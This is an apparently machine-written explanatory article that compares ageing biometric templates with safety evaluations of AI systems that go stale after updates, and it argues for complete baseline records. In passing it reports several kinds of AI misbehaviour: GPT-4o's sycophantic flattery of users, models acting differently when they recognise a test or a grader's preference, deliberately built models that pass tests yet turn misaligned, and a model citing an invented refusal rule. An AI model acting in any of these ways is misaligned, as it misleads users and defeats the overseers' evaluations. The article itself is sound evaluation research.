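# Re-validating AI safety evaluations after deployment, with lessons from ageing biometric templates

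## What a biometric template and a safety evaluation have in common

A safety evaluation tests what harm an AI system could do, or how often it behaves badly, on a chosen set of inputs. Developers run these tests before release, and customers, regulators and researchers cite the results long afterwards. Re-validation means checking whether a result still holds once the system is in use. Biometric systems, which automatically recognise people by their fingerprints, faces, irises or other traits, have a related problem because they store a record of a person once and then compare it with someone who keeps changing.

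OpenAI's model GPT-4o is a good example of the problem in AI. OpenAI put it into ChatGPT in May 2024 and released five major updates over the next year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Each update involved new post-training (the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds). Tests run on the launch model could still be accurate for that model, but ChatGPT's users had been using a different version for months. Then the update of 25 April 2025 made the model noticeably sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation) late on Sunday 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day. So in less than a week the name "GPT-4o" referred to the earlier model, the updated model, the updated model under new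 instructions, and the earlier model again.

OpenAI had evaluated the April update before releasing it, and the results generally looked good. None of its deployment tests measured sycophancy.

### Enrolment, match scores and two kinds of error

A biometric system makes its record of a person at enrolment. A sensor captures a sample, such as an image of a fingertip, and software extracts its distinctive, repeatable features and stores them as the template. On a later visit, the sensor captures a new sample, and the software compares it with the template and returns a match score. If the score exceeds a decision threshold, the system accepts that this is the same person.

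In *Biometric Ageing* (2014), Patrick Grother of NIST, the US standards agency, reported how face-recognition algorithms scored photographs of four sisters taken every year from 1975 to 2014. For one sister, one algorithm gave a score of 0.673 when the two photographs were about five years apart, 0.607 at thirty years and 0.586 at forty. With an assumed threshold of 0.60, the system would still recognise her after thirty years but reject her after forty.

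Now take a whole population, with invented numbers. The system compares 1,000 people with their own templates, and 20 of them score 0.60 or less. Its false non-match rate is 2%. It also makes 100,000 comparisons between different people, and 100 of those score above 0.60, which makes the false match rate 0.1%. Ellavarason and Rathgeb (2013), in *Template Ageing in Iris Biometrics*, write the two rates as functions of the threshold *t*:

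- false match rate at *t* = (different-person scores above *t*) ÷ (all different-person scores)
- false non-match rate at *t* = 1 − (same-person scores above *t*) ÷ (all same-person scores)

Suppose that ten years later 60 of the same 1,000 people score 0.60 or less, which raises the false non-match rate to 6%. The false match rate has barely changed, because strangers don't grow more alike. The operator could lower the threshold to bring the false non-match rate back to 2%, but more strangers would then get through. This is why testers quote one rate at a fixed value of the other. The US identity guideline NIST SP 800-63-4 calls for a false non-match rate below 5%, a figure listed in *Position* (2026), a paper on age-estimation software. The system met that limit at first but misses it after ten years, even though its software hasn't changed.

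Template ageing is usually defined as a rise in error rates caused by "time-related changes in the biometric pattern, its presentation ...". This definition comes from the 2006 edition of ISO/IEC 19795-1, the international standard for testing biometric systems, though Ellavarason and Rathgeb take the wording from a 2002 best-practice guide by Mansfield and Wayman. The current edition, *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), replaced the 2006 one, and ISO/IEC's 2019 draft of it does not list template ageing among its defined terms. NIST's definition is narrower. It counts only irreversible changes to the healthy body part, or to the anatomy around it, that make a person's scores fall steadily with time. A scar or a drooping eyelid can qualify under either definition, but a worn-out sensor fits only the ISO/IEC wording.

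### What a safety evaluation measures

Safety evaluations measure capability, which is what a model can do, and propensity, which is what it tends to do. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which assesses a model built for programming, covers both. It measures capability with a virology test, on which the model scored 23.8% and human experts scored 22.0%, and propensity by testing whether the model gives answers that contradict what it has learned.

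The two behave differently as measurements. In the standard model from psychological testing, the chance of success on a task only goes up with ability:

P = σ(*a*(θ − *b*))

Here θ is the ability, *b* the difficulty of the task, *a* the steepness of the curve, and σ the S-shaped logistic function. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, argue that this cannot work for propensities, because too much of a tendency can do as much damage as too little. They multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

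P = *A* · σ(*a*(θ − *l*)) · σ(*a*(*u* − θ))

Success is now likely only while the propensity θ lies between a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*, and *A* scales the peak to 1. One example offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, or a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15, against $10 and $5). A timid chooser takes the certain $10 and a reckless one takes the chance of $500, so both end up with a lower expected value.

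An outdated dangerous-capability result is worrying only when the system has become able to do more than the record shows. An outdated propensity result can be worrying in two ways, because an update may leave the model helping with things it used to refuse or refusing things it should help with.

Propensities also seem easy to change. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used prompts to raise and lower four propensities in six families of language models, and measured the size of each shift and its effect on the tasks. They did not retrain the models, so a propensity result must describe a model together with its instructions. The four propensities were mild (one was a preference for red over blue), so prompts may not shift a tendency to deceive as readily.

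The instruments are also imprecise. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, including Machiavellianism and the need for power, in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They had a language model rate each test question without seeing the range of propensity that the question was meant to reward. The model's rating matched that range exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends for 83.2%.

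What users meet is the deployed system, and the model is only one part of it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort the changes that providers make after release into three layers:

- **Model:** further training, distillation into a smaller model, or quantization, which stores the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) at lower precision.
- **System:** the system prompt, safety classifiers, retrieval of documents, access to tools, the routing that decides which model answers, and the computing budget for each answer.
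- **Surface:** differences between a chatbot and the programming interface to the same model, or a switch of model in the middle of a session.

A provider can change any of these without changing the product's name. TAIRC's *Version Drift* adds the test's questions, scoring method and date to the list, and calls an evaluation "a dated observation". A result recorded with all of these details is a baseline, but if they are missing, nobody can tell later what the result measured.

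### The comparison, item by item

| Biometrics | Safety evaluation |
|---|---|
| Enrolment | Running the evaluation before release |
| Template | Baseline |
| New sample | The system's present behaviour on the test inputs |
| Match score | How closely present behaviour agrees with the baseline |
| Decision threshold | The rate of bad behaviour at which the decision to deploy would change |
| Distance between a person's usual score and the threshold | Safety margin |
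| Re-enrolment | A new evaluation, and a new baseline |

Suppose a grader (the person or model that labels outputs as acceptable or not) finds 4 harmful answers in 1,000 at release, and the developer would withdraw the system at 10. The safety margin is 6 in 1,000. Six months later, the same test finds 7. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, but if it is real, half the margin has gone. A system that started at 9 would have had a margin of only 1 in 1,000, much like a person who scores 0.61 the day after enrolment and will soon have trouble being recognised at the door.

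The ISO/IEC definition applies well to safety evaluations, and better than NIST's. Its three causes of ageing correspond to the three things that can change after an evaluation. A change in the biometric pattern corresponds to a change in the system, a change in presentation (how people place a finger or face a camera) to a change in what users type, and a change in the sensor to a change in the measurement, such as a new grader.

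Biometric error rates do not transfer well to AI safety evaluations. If a woman's face no longer matches her template after forty years, rejecting her is a mistake because she is still the same person. When an AI system no longer matches its baseline after an update, the system has usually changed, so a mismatch is the correct result. The more serious mistake is accepting a changed system as the one that was tested.

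The comparison between template ageing and ageing safety evaluations is an analogy with no established theory behind it, and nobody appears to have published it before. The nearest precedent is Bruckner (2026). *One Token Is Enough* uses the biometric procedure to find out which model a provider is really serving. Bruckner asked 165 models trivial questions, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, and treated the spread of each model's answers as its fingerprint. The procedure has an enrolment, a score and a threshold, and with the full set of questions it reaches an equal error rate (the point where the two kinds of error are equally common) of 7.3%. Bruckner also notes that fingerprints drift as providers update their models, so somebody must refresh the enrolment. But the procedure only checks which model is running, so a model could pass it when a safety result about the surrounding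 system no longer holds.

Other writers have reached similar ideas without drawing on biometrics. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) draws on psychological testing to propose a model profile that has a drift status and an expiry date and is valid only under stated conditions. *Recursive Governance* (2026) deals with software that monitors AI agents by comparing their reasoning with a stored baseline. Under its rules, a new model version immediately voids that baseline, and the agent stays suspended until it passes validation again.

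### Where the comparison fails

A biometric system compares a person with their stored template at every use. When templates age, the system rejects people, who complain and get re-enrolled. If the operator also logs the comparison scores with their dates, as Grother recommends, it can see the decline before the complaints begin. Nobody compares a safety evaluation report with the system's present behaviour unless somebody arranges to. OpenAI caught the sycophantic update over a weekend by watching early usage and listening to users, which worked because flattery is easy to notice. A small rise in the share of dangerous requests that a model helps with would not deny anyone access, and the users who benefited would have no reason to complain.

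Faces and typing rhythms change on their own. Most adults' faces change slowly, but typing rhythms drift within weeks, as *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics* (2026) found. Fixed model weights do not age. If they are run in the same way on the same inputs, they will behave next year as they do today, apart from the ordinary randomness of their outputs. Time alone is therefore a poor reason to distrust an evaluation. It matters only because people may change the system, its uses or the test in the meantime. A model that keeps learning while it serves users would be an exception. Developers currently freeze the weights, evaluate them, and then serve them for months, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*. Continual learning would remove the freeze, and the model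 could then age much as a face does.

AI systems change in steps. Grother's simplest model of ageing is a straight line, with accuracy falling by a fixed amount each year. Real ageing departs from this in several ways that Grother lists, but an operator can still plan around a gradual decline. A deployed model may stay the same for three months and then become a different model in a day. DeepSeek's identifier "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count. The size of a step is also a poor guide to its effect. OpenAI's early view of the April update was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have made the model sycophantic. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that a model can pass every test of its visible responses and still become misaligned after a single harmless training update, and it demonstrates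 this in language models built for the purpose. Because these models were built deliberately, they show that such failures are possible but not how often they would arise by accident. Even so, an evaluator cannot assume that a system which passed last month, and has changed only slightly since, would pass again.

The last difference is that an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently, which a fingertip cannot do. People can try to cheat a scanner, but the ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate subversion, so its error rates describe people who are not trying to fool the machine. MINT Research's *Frontier Model Risks and Assurance* (2026) cites experiments by Axel Højmark and colleagues in which models changed their behaviour when the researchers changed what the models believed a grader preferred. If a model behaves differently because it recognises re-validation as a test, a result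 that agrees with the baseline shows only that the model still behaves the same way in tests, and its behaviour with users could have changed a lot since the baseline.

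## How fast biometric matching gets worse after enrolment

Measuring how quickly a template goes out of date takes years of repeated samples from the same people, and few organisations collect those on purpose. The largest studies of adults therefore use police records, because the police photograph and fingerprint people each time they are arrested. Traits age at very different rates. Typing rhythms drift within weeks, while matching software still accepts nearly all good-quality adult fingerprints after twelve years.

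### A separate line for each person

In *Longitudinal study of fingerprint recognition* (2015), Soweon Yoon and Anil Jain studied 15,597 people whom police in Michigan had booked repeatedly, over periods of up to twelve years. The obvious way to analyse such records is to sort the comparisons by elapsed time and average the scores at each gap. But different people supply the short gaps and the long ones, so the average could fall simply because the long gaps come from people who always scored badly. A multilevel model gets round this by fitting a line to each person's scores and then describing how the lines vary across the population. Deb, Best-Rowden and Jain, in *Face Recognition Performance Under Aging*, apply the same kind of model to faces and write its two levels like this:

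- for one person: Yᵢⱼ = π₀ᵢ + π₁ᵢ · ΔTᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ
- across people: π₀ᵢ = γ₀₀ + b₀ᵢ and π₁ᵢ = γ₁₀ + b₁ᵢ

Yᵢⱼ is the score from matching person *i*'s template against their sample number *j*, and ΔTᵢⱼ is the number of years between the two. The person's line starts at π₀ᵢ and changes by π₁ᵢ each year. Each score differs from the line by εᵢⱼ, because of a smudged print or bad lighting, for example. In the second row, γ₀₀ and γ₁₀ are the average start and the average yearly change across everyone, while b₀ᵢ and b₁ᵢ are this person's differences from those averages. When someone quotes "the" rate of ageing for a biometric system, they usually mean γ₁₀, which doesn't measure how large the b₁ᵢ are.

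Yoon and Jain found that fingerprint match scores fell significantly as the time between two prints grew, but accuracy hardly changed. Deb and colleagues summarise accuracy in that study as stable for the full twelve years at false match rates between 0.01% and 0.00001%. The chance of accepting the right person stayed close to 1 because the scores started so far above the threshold that twelve years of decline did not bring them near it. Image quality explained more of the variation in scores than elapsed time did, so a badly taken print could lower a score more than several years of ageing.

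Match scores were falling all along, but an operator who counted only rejections would have seen no change. A safety evaluation that records only whether each output passed loses the same early warning.

### Better software lasts longer without ageing more slowly

Lacey Best-Rowden and Jain had already used the model on faces. Their larger collection came from the sheriff's office of Pinellas County, Florida, and held 147,784 mugshots of 18,007 people. They calculated the band expected to contain 99% of people's individual lines, and when its lower edge would reach the threshold. With the threshold set for a false match rate of 0.01%, this happened after 6.5 years. For a second police collection, tested with a different matcher (the software that compares samples), the time was 5.5 years. At the looser false match rate of 0.1%, the figures were 8.5 and 8 years.

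Deb and colleagues then repeated the Florida analysis with a newer version of the same vendor's matcher, and the result rose from 6.5 years to 10.5. The faces were the same, so the four extra years came entirely from the software.

The new version's scores fell slightly faster with ageing than the old version's, by 0.143 standard deviations a year against 0.136. Each figure uses the spread of that version's own same-person scores as its unit, so a difference this small means little. The new version had a wider margin between same-person scores and the threshold. It separated same-person scores from different-person scores more cleanly, so the threshold could come down from 0.53 to 0.49 while the same-person scores moved up. Deb and colleagues suggest that this is the likely reason the new version works for longer after enrolment.

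They also ran two vendors' matchers on the same 82,450 mugshots from the Michigan State Police. The average yearly declines were nearly identical, at 0.108 and 0.104 standard deviations, but vendor A's matcher lasted 9.5 years by the 99% criterion and vendor B's only 5.5. Much of the gap came from photograph quality, which affected vendor B's scores more. Once the model allowed for quality, the figures became 10.5 and 8.5 years. Without that adjustment, the effect of poor photographs on vendor B's matcher would have looked like ageing.

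Differences between groups of people also depended on the matcher. Vendor A's matcher gave women lower scores than men, although both groups' scores declined at about the same rate. Vendor B's matcher scored men and women almost alike but gave black people higher scores than white people. White people's scores fell faster than black people's with both matchers. Deb and colleagues think the vendors' training data probably explains the disagreement. The measured rate of ageing therefore depends on the matching software as well as the trait, and a rate of change in a safety evaluation would likewise depend on the grader.

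Those matchers are about a decade old, and more recent evidence is limited. In its continuing test of face search, NIST (2021) included a table of how missed matches increase with the time between two photographs. By February 2023, its rankings had separate categories for mugshots at least 12 years apart and border photographs at least 10 years apart, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Idemia led the search through 12 million mugshots, with 99.88% correct, while NEC led on the mugshots at least 12 years apart. This could mean the best matcher overall is not the best across long gaps, but tiny differences can decide the top places in such rankings.

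In the best-controlled recent study, *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ*, Schulz, Funk and colleagues (2025) photographed volunteers at a German university test centre for more than two and a half years. They always used the same studio and lighting, which mugshot studies can't control. One commercial matcher gave an average same-person score of 0.9885 on a scale from 0 to 1, and no same-person score fell below 0.755, the threshold the researchers thought realistic. The average loss in score compared with the enrolment photograph was 0.0093 in the first year, 0.0149 in the second and 0.0155 in the third.

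Even this small decline is probably overstated. The first-year figure seems to include each enrolment photograph compared with itself, which shows no loss and so makes the drop to the second year look bigger than it was. From the second year to the third, the average score changed by only 0.0006. Scores varied more from one day to another than over the whole period. A camera view from 45° below lowered the average score to 0.89, a drop about seven times the loss over three years. At that angle the system rejected 17% of attempts, mostly because the software could not make a template from the picture. The open-source matchers in the study declined faster than the commercial ones.

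### Children and older people

*DG JRC Study on Age and Ageing in Fingerprints*, by Galbally, Haraksim and Beslay of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, used about 400,000 images of 250,000 fingers collected by a passport authority. The two prints in a pair were taken up to seven years apart. The study distinguishes the age effect, which is how well a system recognises people of a given age, from the ageing effect, which is how much a person's scores fall as time passes after enrolment. For example, a system could be poor at recognising 80-year-olds from the day it enrols them without getting any worse afterwards.

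Over seven years, scores fell by about 15% for teenagers and young adults and by about 50% for children under 13. For people over 65, the study's poster reports a fall of about 30%, but the team's later journal article, *A Study of Age and Ageing in Fingerprint Biometrics*, reports about 15%, the same as for young adults. The article is the safer source, and this evidence doesn't justify confidence that older people's fingerprints age faster. Galbally and colleagues also estimate that accuracy starts to decline at around 40 to 45. Their database held nobody between 26 and 65, so this estimate interpolates across a forty-year gap.

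Children's fingerprints change because their fingers grow. Software usually compares the positions of minutiae (points where a ridge ends or splits), and growth moves these points further apart. Galbally and colleagues suggest that a good model of finger growth could predict where the points will be several years later. The operator could then correct the old template without calling the child back. This works only because growth follows a pattern, and there's no obvious equivalent for a retrained AI model.

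A 50% fall in scores does not mean that half of the children will be rejected. That depends on the threshold, and the poster's percentages don't include it. For children's faces there are figures for rejections. Singh, Bahmani and Schuckers (2024), in *Longitudinal Evaluation of Child Face Recognition and the Impact of Underlying Age*, photographed 330 children aged 3 to 18 every six months for up to eight years. They fixed the threshold at an overall false match rate of 0.1% and left it there. The false non-match rate was:

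- 1.5% for gaps of up to 2 years
- 4.3% for gaps of 2.5 to 4 years
- 12.8% for gaps of 4.5 to 6 years
- 28.7% for gaps of 6.5 to 8 years

The rejection rate rose faster with each gap, but the children's faces probably weren't changing any faster. If the scores at each gap form a bell curve of constant width, a false non-match rate of 1.5% means that the average score is 2.2 standard deviations above the threshold. The later rates put it 1.7, 1.1 and 0.6 above. A steady loss of about half a standard deviation every two years is therefore enough to produce the pattern. Rejections rise slowly while only the tail of the curve lies below the threshold, then quickly as the middle, where more of the scores lie, approaches it. An operator who drew a straight line through the first two rejection rates would have predicted about 10% for the last group, roughly a third of the true figure.

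The averages also hide differences between age groups. At the longest gap, the system wrongly rejected 37% of comparisons for children who enrolled at 3 to 5 and 20% for those who enrolled at 5.5 to 7, but the rate for those who enrolled at 7.5 to 9 was almost as high as for the youngest. Small numbers may partly explain this uneven pattern. Only 20 of the youngest group had photographs that far apart, and only four of those who enrolled at 11.5 to 13. Singh and colleagues averaged the five age groups equally, so those four children count for as much in the overall 28.7% as 51 children in another group. Weighting the groups by size would change the overall rate very little, but four children are far too few to give a reliable rate for the oldest group.

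Studies of children are also hard to interpret because the time since enrolment and the child's age increase together. Separating the effect of an ageing template from the effect of the child's growth therefore takes careful statistics. *Nine Years of Pediatric Iris Recognition* (2025) describes this problem for iris recognition.

The same matcher, MagFace, does far worse on very young children. In *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* (2026), it accepted only 47.55% of genuine comparisons at the first follow-up session, at a false match rate of 0.1%. That share fell little further over later sessions, up to two years after enrolment, so someone who looked only at the rate of decline would call the system stable.

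Older software can also perform poorly on older children. In a study that Singh and colleagues cite, Debayan Deb and co-authors tested an earlier matcher, FaceNet, on 919 children aged 2 to 18. Its false non-match rate rose from 16% after one year to 40% after three. FaceNet and MagFace were tested on different databases, so the software may not explain the whole gap between them.

### From weeks to decades

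Typing rhythm ages fastest of the traits here. For *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, Simon Parkinson and colleagues had 85 people type 40 fixed passwords four times each, once a week for eight weeks. They built templates from up to five recent sessions and compared them with typing from zero to seven weeks later, using four matchers that ranged from a simple distance measure to two neural networks. Over seven weeks, the equal error rate rose from 14.6% to 25.5% for the most accurate matcher and from 27.2% to 37.1% for the least accurate. On average, each week added 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a wrong decision.

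These equal error rates assume that the threshold is reset at each gap. If a working system kept its original threshold, most of the added errors would probably be false rejections of its own users. None of the four matchers could protect an account alone, because with the threshold set to accept 1% of impostors, they rejected between 80% and 95% of genuine attempts.

The four matchers began 12.6 points apart, and seven weeks of ageing added between 9.8 and 12.1 points to each. Their ranking never changed. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that a buyer can choose a matcher by its initial accuracy and deal with ageing by re-enrolling people. This agrees with the mugshot results, in which the margin affected how long a matcher lasted much more than the slope did.

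The researchers also hoped to learn which matcher ages fastest, but this was harder. In their main analysis, the most accurate matcher aged about as fast as the simple one. Under an equally reasonable statistical model, the most accurate matcher appeared to age faster. The only difference that held in every check was that the least accurate matcher aged more slowly than the simple one. The researchers suspect that its error was already so high that it had little room to get worse. Retraining the least accurate matcher on the same data with different random numbers also produced more than half as much variation as changing the group of people tested. Small differences in the rate of ageing between two systems are therefore doubtful if they come from one training run and one statistical model.

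*Ageing Drift in Binary Face Templates* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025) measures how fast matching gets worse for compact face codes. A neural network turns a photograph into a long list of numbers. The researchers reduced this list to 64 or 128 numbers and recorded only whether each was positive. The resulting string of ones and zeros is short enough to compare on a smart card. The comparison counts the bits that differ, so here a higher count means a worse match. For each of 566 people with photographs from at least three different ages, the researchers fitted a line to the number of differing bits over time. The median slope was 1.36 bits per decade for the 64-bit code (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 1.66) and 2.57 for the 128-bit code (2.05 to 3.14).

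Ganmati and colleagues conclude that shorter codes withstand ageing better at a fixed threshold. This is true if both codes are allowed the same number of differing bits, but a designer would normally allow more for a longer code. The two codes drift almost equally as a share of their length, at 2.1% and 2.0% per decade. The photographs came from a public collection and were not taken in a controlled studio, so part of the slope may reflect changes in cameras and lighting. The study also reports error rates by age group, but the youngest adults have the most errors in its table and the oldest have the most in its text, so the slopes are more usable than these error rates.

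| Trait and people | Study | Time since enrolment | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing rhythm, 85 people | Parkinson and colleagues | 7 weeks | Equal error rate up from 14.6% to 25.5% (best matcher) |
| Infants' and toddlers' faces | *Evaluating Deep Learning-Based Face Recognition for Infants and Toddlers* | 2 years | Poor from the first follow-up, with little further loss |
| Adults' faces in a studio | Schulz and colleagues | Over 2.5 years | Average score down by less than 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1 |
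| Fingerprints, under 13 | Galbally and colleagues | 7 years | Scores down about 50% |
| Fingerprints, teenagers and young adults | Galbally and colleagues | 7 years | Scores down about 15% |
| Children's faces | Singh and colleagues | 6.5 to 8 years | False non-match rate up from 1.5% to 28.7% |
| Adults' faces in mugshots | Deb and colleagues | 8.5 to 10.5 years | 99% of people's trend lines still above the threshold, at average image quality |
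| Adults' fingerprints | Yoon and Jain | Up to 12 years | Scores down, acceptance still close to 1 |
| Compact face codes | Ganmati and colleagues | Per decade | About 2% of the bits |

The rows can't be ranked exactly because some give error rates and others give scores. A 15% fall in fingerprint scores may cause no rejections, while an 11-point rise in the equal error rate means many more wrong decisions.

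### Time to failure is margin divided by slope

If a score falls in a straight line, a simple division gives the time until it reaches the threshold:

time to failure = (score now − threshold) ÷ yearly loss

The score for the sister in Grother's photographs fell from 0.673 five years after the first photograph to 0.607 at thirty years, or about 0.0026 a year. At five years, her score was 0.073 above the assumed threshold of 0.60. At that rate of decline, it would reach the threshold in another 28 years, so the system should start to reject her about 33 years after the first photograph. This fits her scores at thirty and forty years.

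Describing a whole population requires the multilevel model. For vendor A's newer matcher on the Florida mugshots, the average person's score starts 0.72 standard deviations above the mean of all same-person scores and falls by 0.143 a year. The published figure of 10.5 years implies a threshold about 2.8 standard deviations below that mean, so the average person starts with a margin of about 3.5. The standard deviation between people is 0.50 for starting scores and 0.06 for yearly losses. In the table, an unlucky person is two of these standard deviations worse than average in starting score, yearly loss, or both.

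| Person | Margin at enrolment | Yearly loss | Years to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 3.5 | 0.143 | 24 |
| Starts low | 2.5 | 0.143 | 17.5 |
| Ages fast | 3.5 | 0.263 | 13 |
| Starts low and ages fast | 2.5 | 0.263 | 9.5 |

The average person's template lasts 24 years, well beyond the 16 years the data covers, while the unluckiest person's lasts less than ten. Only about one person in 2,000 would be that unlucky in both respects, but a national identity system with 50 million people would have 25,000 of them. Some real cases are worse. Deb and colleagues show two mugshots of one person, taken at 19 and 25, that scored 0.41, below even the looser threshold of 0.42.

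The division also overestimates how long matching stays reliable, because it gives the time at which a person's line reaches the threshold. Scores for individual photographs scatter around that line, so by then the system is rejecting about half the photographs. For the average person, one photograph in a hundred would already fail after about 16 years. The 99% figures in the mugshot studies have the same weakness, because they describe people's lines and leave out the scatter.

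The formula also needs a good estimate of the slope, which a short study can't provide. In the German studio, the margin was 0.9885 − 0.755, or about 0.23. Dividing this by the change between the first and second years (0.0056) gives 42 years, but dividing it by the change between the second and third years (0.0006) gives almost 400.

For a safety evaluation, the margin is usually easier to find than the slope. The earlier system had a safety margin of 6 harmful answers in 1,000. If each update added one harmful answer per 1,000, the system would reach the limit after six updates, whether those took two months or two years. But updates aren't equal in size, so this calculation gives at best a rough idea of how much the system can change before it reaches the limit. Each kind of harm also needs its own calculation. A system might average 4 harmful answers in 1,000 overall but already give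 9 in 1,000 on questions about self-harm, and those questions would reach the limit first even if every category got worse at the same speed.

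## Record what was evaluated and check that it is what is being served

To find out how much of a safety margin is left, an evaluator has to repeat the original test on the current system. That requires a record of what the test covered, and published reports often have gaps. *EvalCards* (2025) describes how difficult it was to gather consistent evaluation details for just three popular models. A poor image at enrolment can harm fingerprint matching more than several years of ageing, but an incomplete evaluation record is worse because it may leave nothing to compare the new result with.

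### What a baseline must contain

The record starts with the name of a snapshot, because many of the names customers use in their software are aliases, which a provider can point to a newer version at any time. Abraham and Bucknall found ten releases of one such alias, "deepseek-chat", in DeepSeek's own notes. These were therefore not silent updates, but a result recorded only under the alias could belong to any of the ten. If a provider offers only an alias, the evaluator should also record the date and, where the provider shows it, the version behind the alias.

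The same snapshot can also behave differently depending on who serves it. The LessWrong post *the name is not the model* compares two routes to a model with the same name and version. On one route, the model justified about one in ten refusals by citing a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that was not in the logged system prompt, and on the other it never did. The caller can't tell whether the model invented the rule or a hidden layer of software supplied it. A baseline therefore needs to record the route, system prompt, filters and tools as well as the snapshot.

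A provider that wants to keep its system prompt secret can publish a hash of it, as TAIRC suggests. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing one character of the file changes the string. If the provider publishes a new hash with every revision, outsiders can tell when the prompt has changed without reading it.

The test itself needs the same care. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, advises evaluators always to use the same graders and scoring criteria when they compare results over time. It allows them to adapt prompts and settings when the aim is to find the most a model can do, because a prompt that suited the old model may make the new one look weaker than it is. They must document each change and its effect. The guidance is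 mainly about capability tests. In a propensity test, the instructions are part of what the evaluator is measuring, so they should stay fixed.

Here is a record for the invented system that gave 4 harmful answers in 1,000. Temperature and top-p are sampling settings, which control how random the choice of each token (a word or piece of a word) is.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the support assistant give harmful answers to risky questions? Withdraw at 10 in 1,000. |
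| Snapshot | example-model-2026-03-02 (pinned, not an alias) |
| Route | Developer's own programming interface |
| System prompt | Version 14, full text on file, with its hash |
| Filters | Input filter 2.3 and output filter 2.1, both on |
| Tools and documents | Web search off; help articles as of 28 February 2026 |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0.7, top-p 0.95, limit of 1,024 tokens |
| Test items | Set 5, items 1 to 1,000, one answer each, a new conversation every time |
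| Grader | judge-model-2026-01-15, prompt version 3, rubric version 2; two people checked 100 of its labels |
| Date | 9 March 2026 |
| Result | 4 harmful answers in 1,000 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.2) |
| Raw outputs | All 1,000 answers with their labels, including refusals and errors |

In the AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the network's Canadian member recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model succeeds on 83 of 100 tasks, and the interval is 74% to 89%. The same calculation for 4 in 1,000 gives an upper end of 10.2 in 1,000, just past the limit of 10. The safety margin looked like 6 in 1,000, but a test of this size can't rule out that there was no margin.

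Raw outputs are the easiest item to throw away, and nobody can recreate them once the provider retires the snapshot. Suppose the count of harmful answers later rises from 4 to 7. The same four questions might still fail, along with three more, or the update might have fixed those four and broken seven others. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, measures this difference with a simple statistic:

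*D* = the share of test requests *x* for which *g*(old version, *x*) ≠ *g*(new version, *x*)

Here *g* is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If the outcomes are "harmful" and "not harmful", *D* is 3 in 1,000 in the first case and 11 in 1,000 in the second, although the totals are identical. The statistic misses any change within a type, such as a harmful answer becoming far more detailed. Random sampling will also flip some outcomes between two runs of an unchanged system. Running the baseline twice shows how many flips to expect.

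Some of the evaluation record has to stay private. The AAIMES Network advises evaluators to withhold dangerous material and to keep some test items unpublished, so that developers don't train later models on them.

### Chain of custody

A complete record helps outsiders only if they can tell whether the system they are using matches it. Abraham and Bucknall call this link between record and system a chain of custody, and their Silent Updates Scorecard (August 2026) measures how much of it companies make public. They scored nine companies that offer their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and seven hosts, which run models from several developers. Their 29 questions include ones on version names, release notes and whether a safety evaluation identifies the model it tested. One researcher scored the companies using public documents and ordinary access to their APIs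 (the interfaces software uses to send requests to a model). The other checked whether the evidence supported each score. When all nine companies scored zero on a question, they searched for counterexamples.

Of the nine companies:

- 9 use version numbers or dates in their model names
- 7 publish safety results as numbers
- 5 document a model name that customers can pin
- 2 publish which snapshot each alias points to
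- 1 names the exact snapshot it evaluated
- 0 let an outsider confirm that the served system is the evaluated one

The problem is mostly poor records of what was tested, rather than a lack of safety testing. In the GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanies the model, OpenAI gives detailed results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". Customers use dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot produced the results. Anthropic is the one company that names its evaluated snapshot, and it reports that it tested the final released version of Claude Opus 4.7. However, some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards. Using the highest score is a cautious way to estimate the worst case, but it makes a poor baseline because nobody can repeat the test on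 the same model.

Even a perfect label wouldn't let customers confirm what they are being served. The provider supplies the model name in an API response, and customers can't check the weights, system prompt or filters behind it. Chatbot users know even less, because none of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses.

These zeros reflect only what the public can verify, so they are not evidence that any company served a different model from the one it tested or keeps poor internal records. The totals, which ranged from 8 points out of 37 for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, may contain errors because there was only one scorer. The zero for confirming the served system is more reliable, because one good counterexample would have overturned it and the researchers found none.

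Results also don't carry over reliably between hosts. By default, Microsoft's Azure adds a content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so a refusal rate measured on one may not hold for the other. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs each model, but the other six hosts don't.

Replicate, another host, provides a firmer link by identifying each deployment with a hash of its contents and keeping old versions available. An evaluator can record the hash in March and call the same version in September. Outsiders still have to trust Replicate to run the version it names, and a company that builds a product on that version will add its own prompts and filters, which need their own hashes. But the method already works in a commercial service, so technical limits are unlikely to explain its absence elsewhere.

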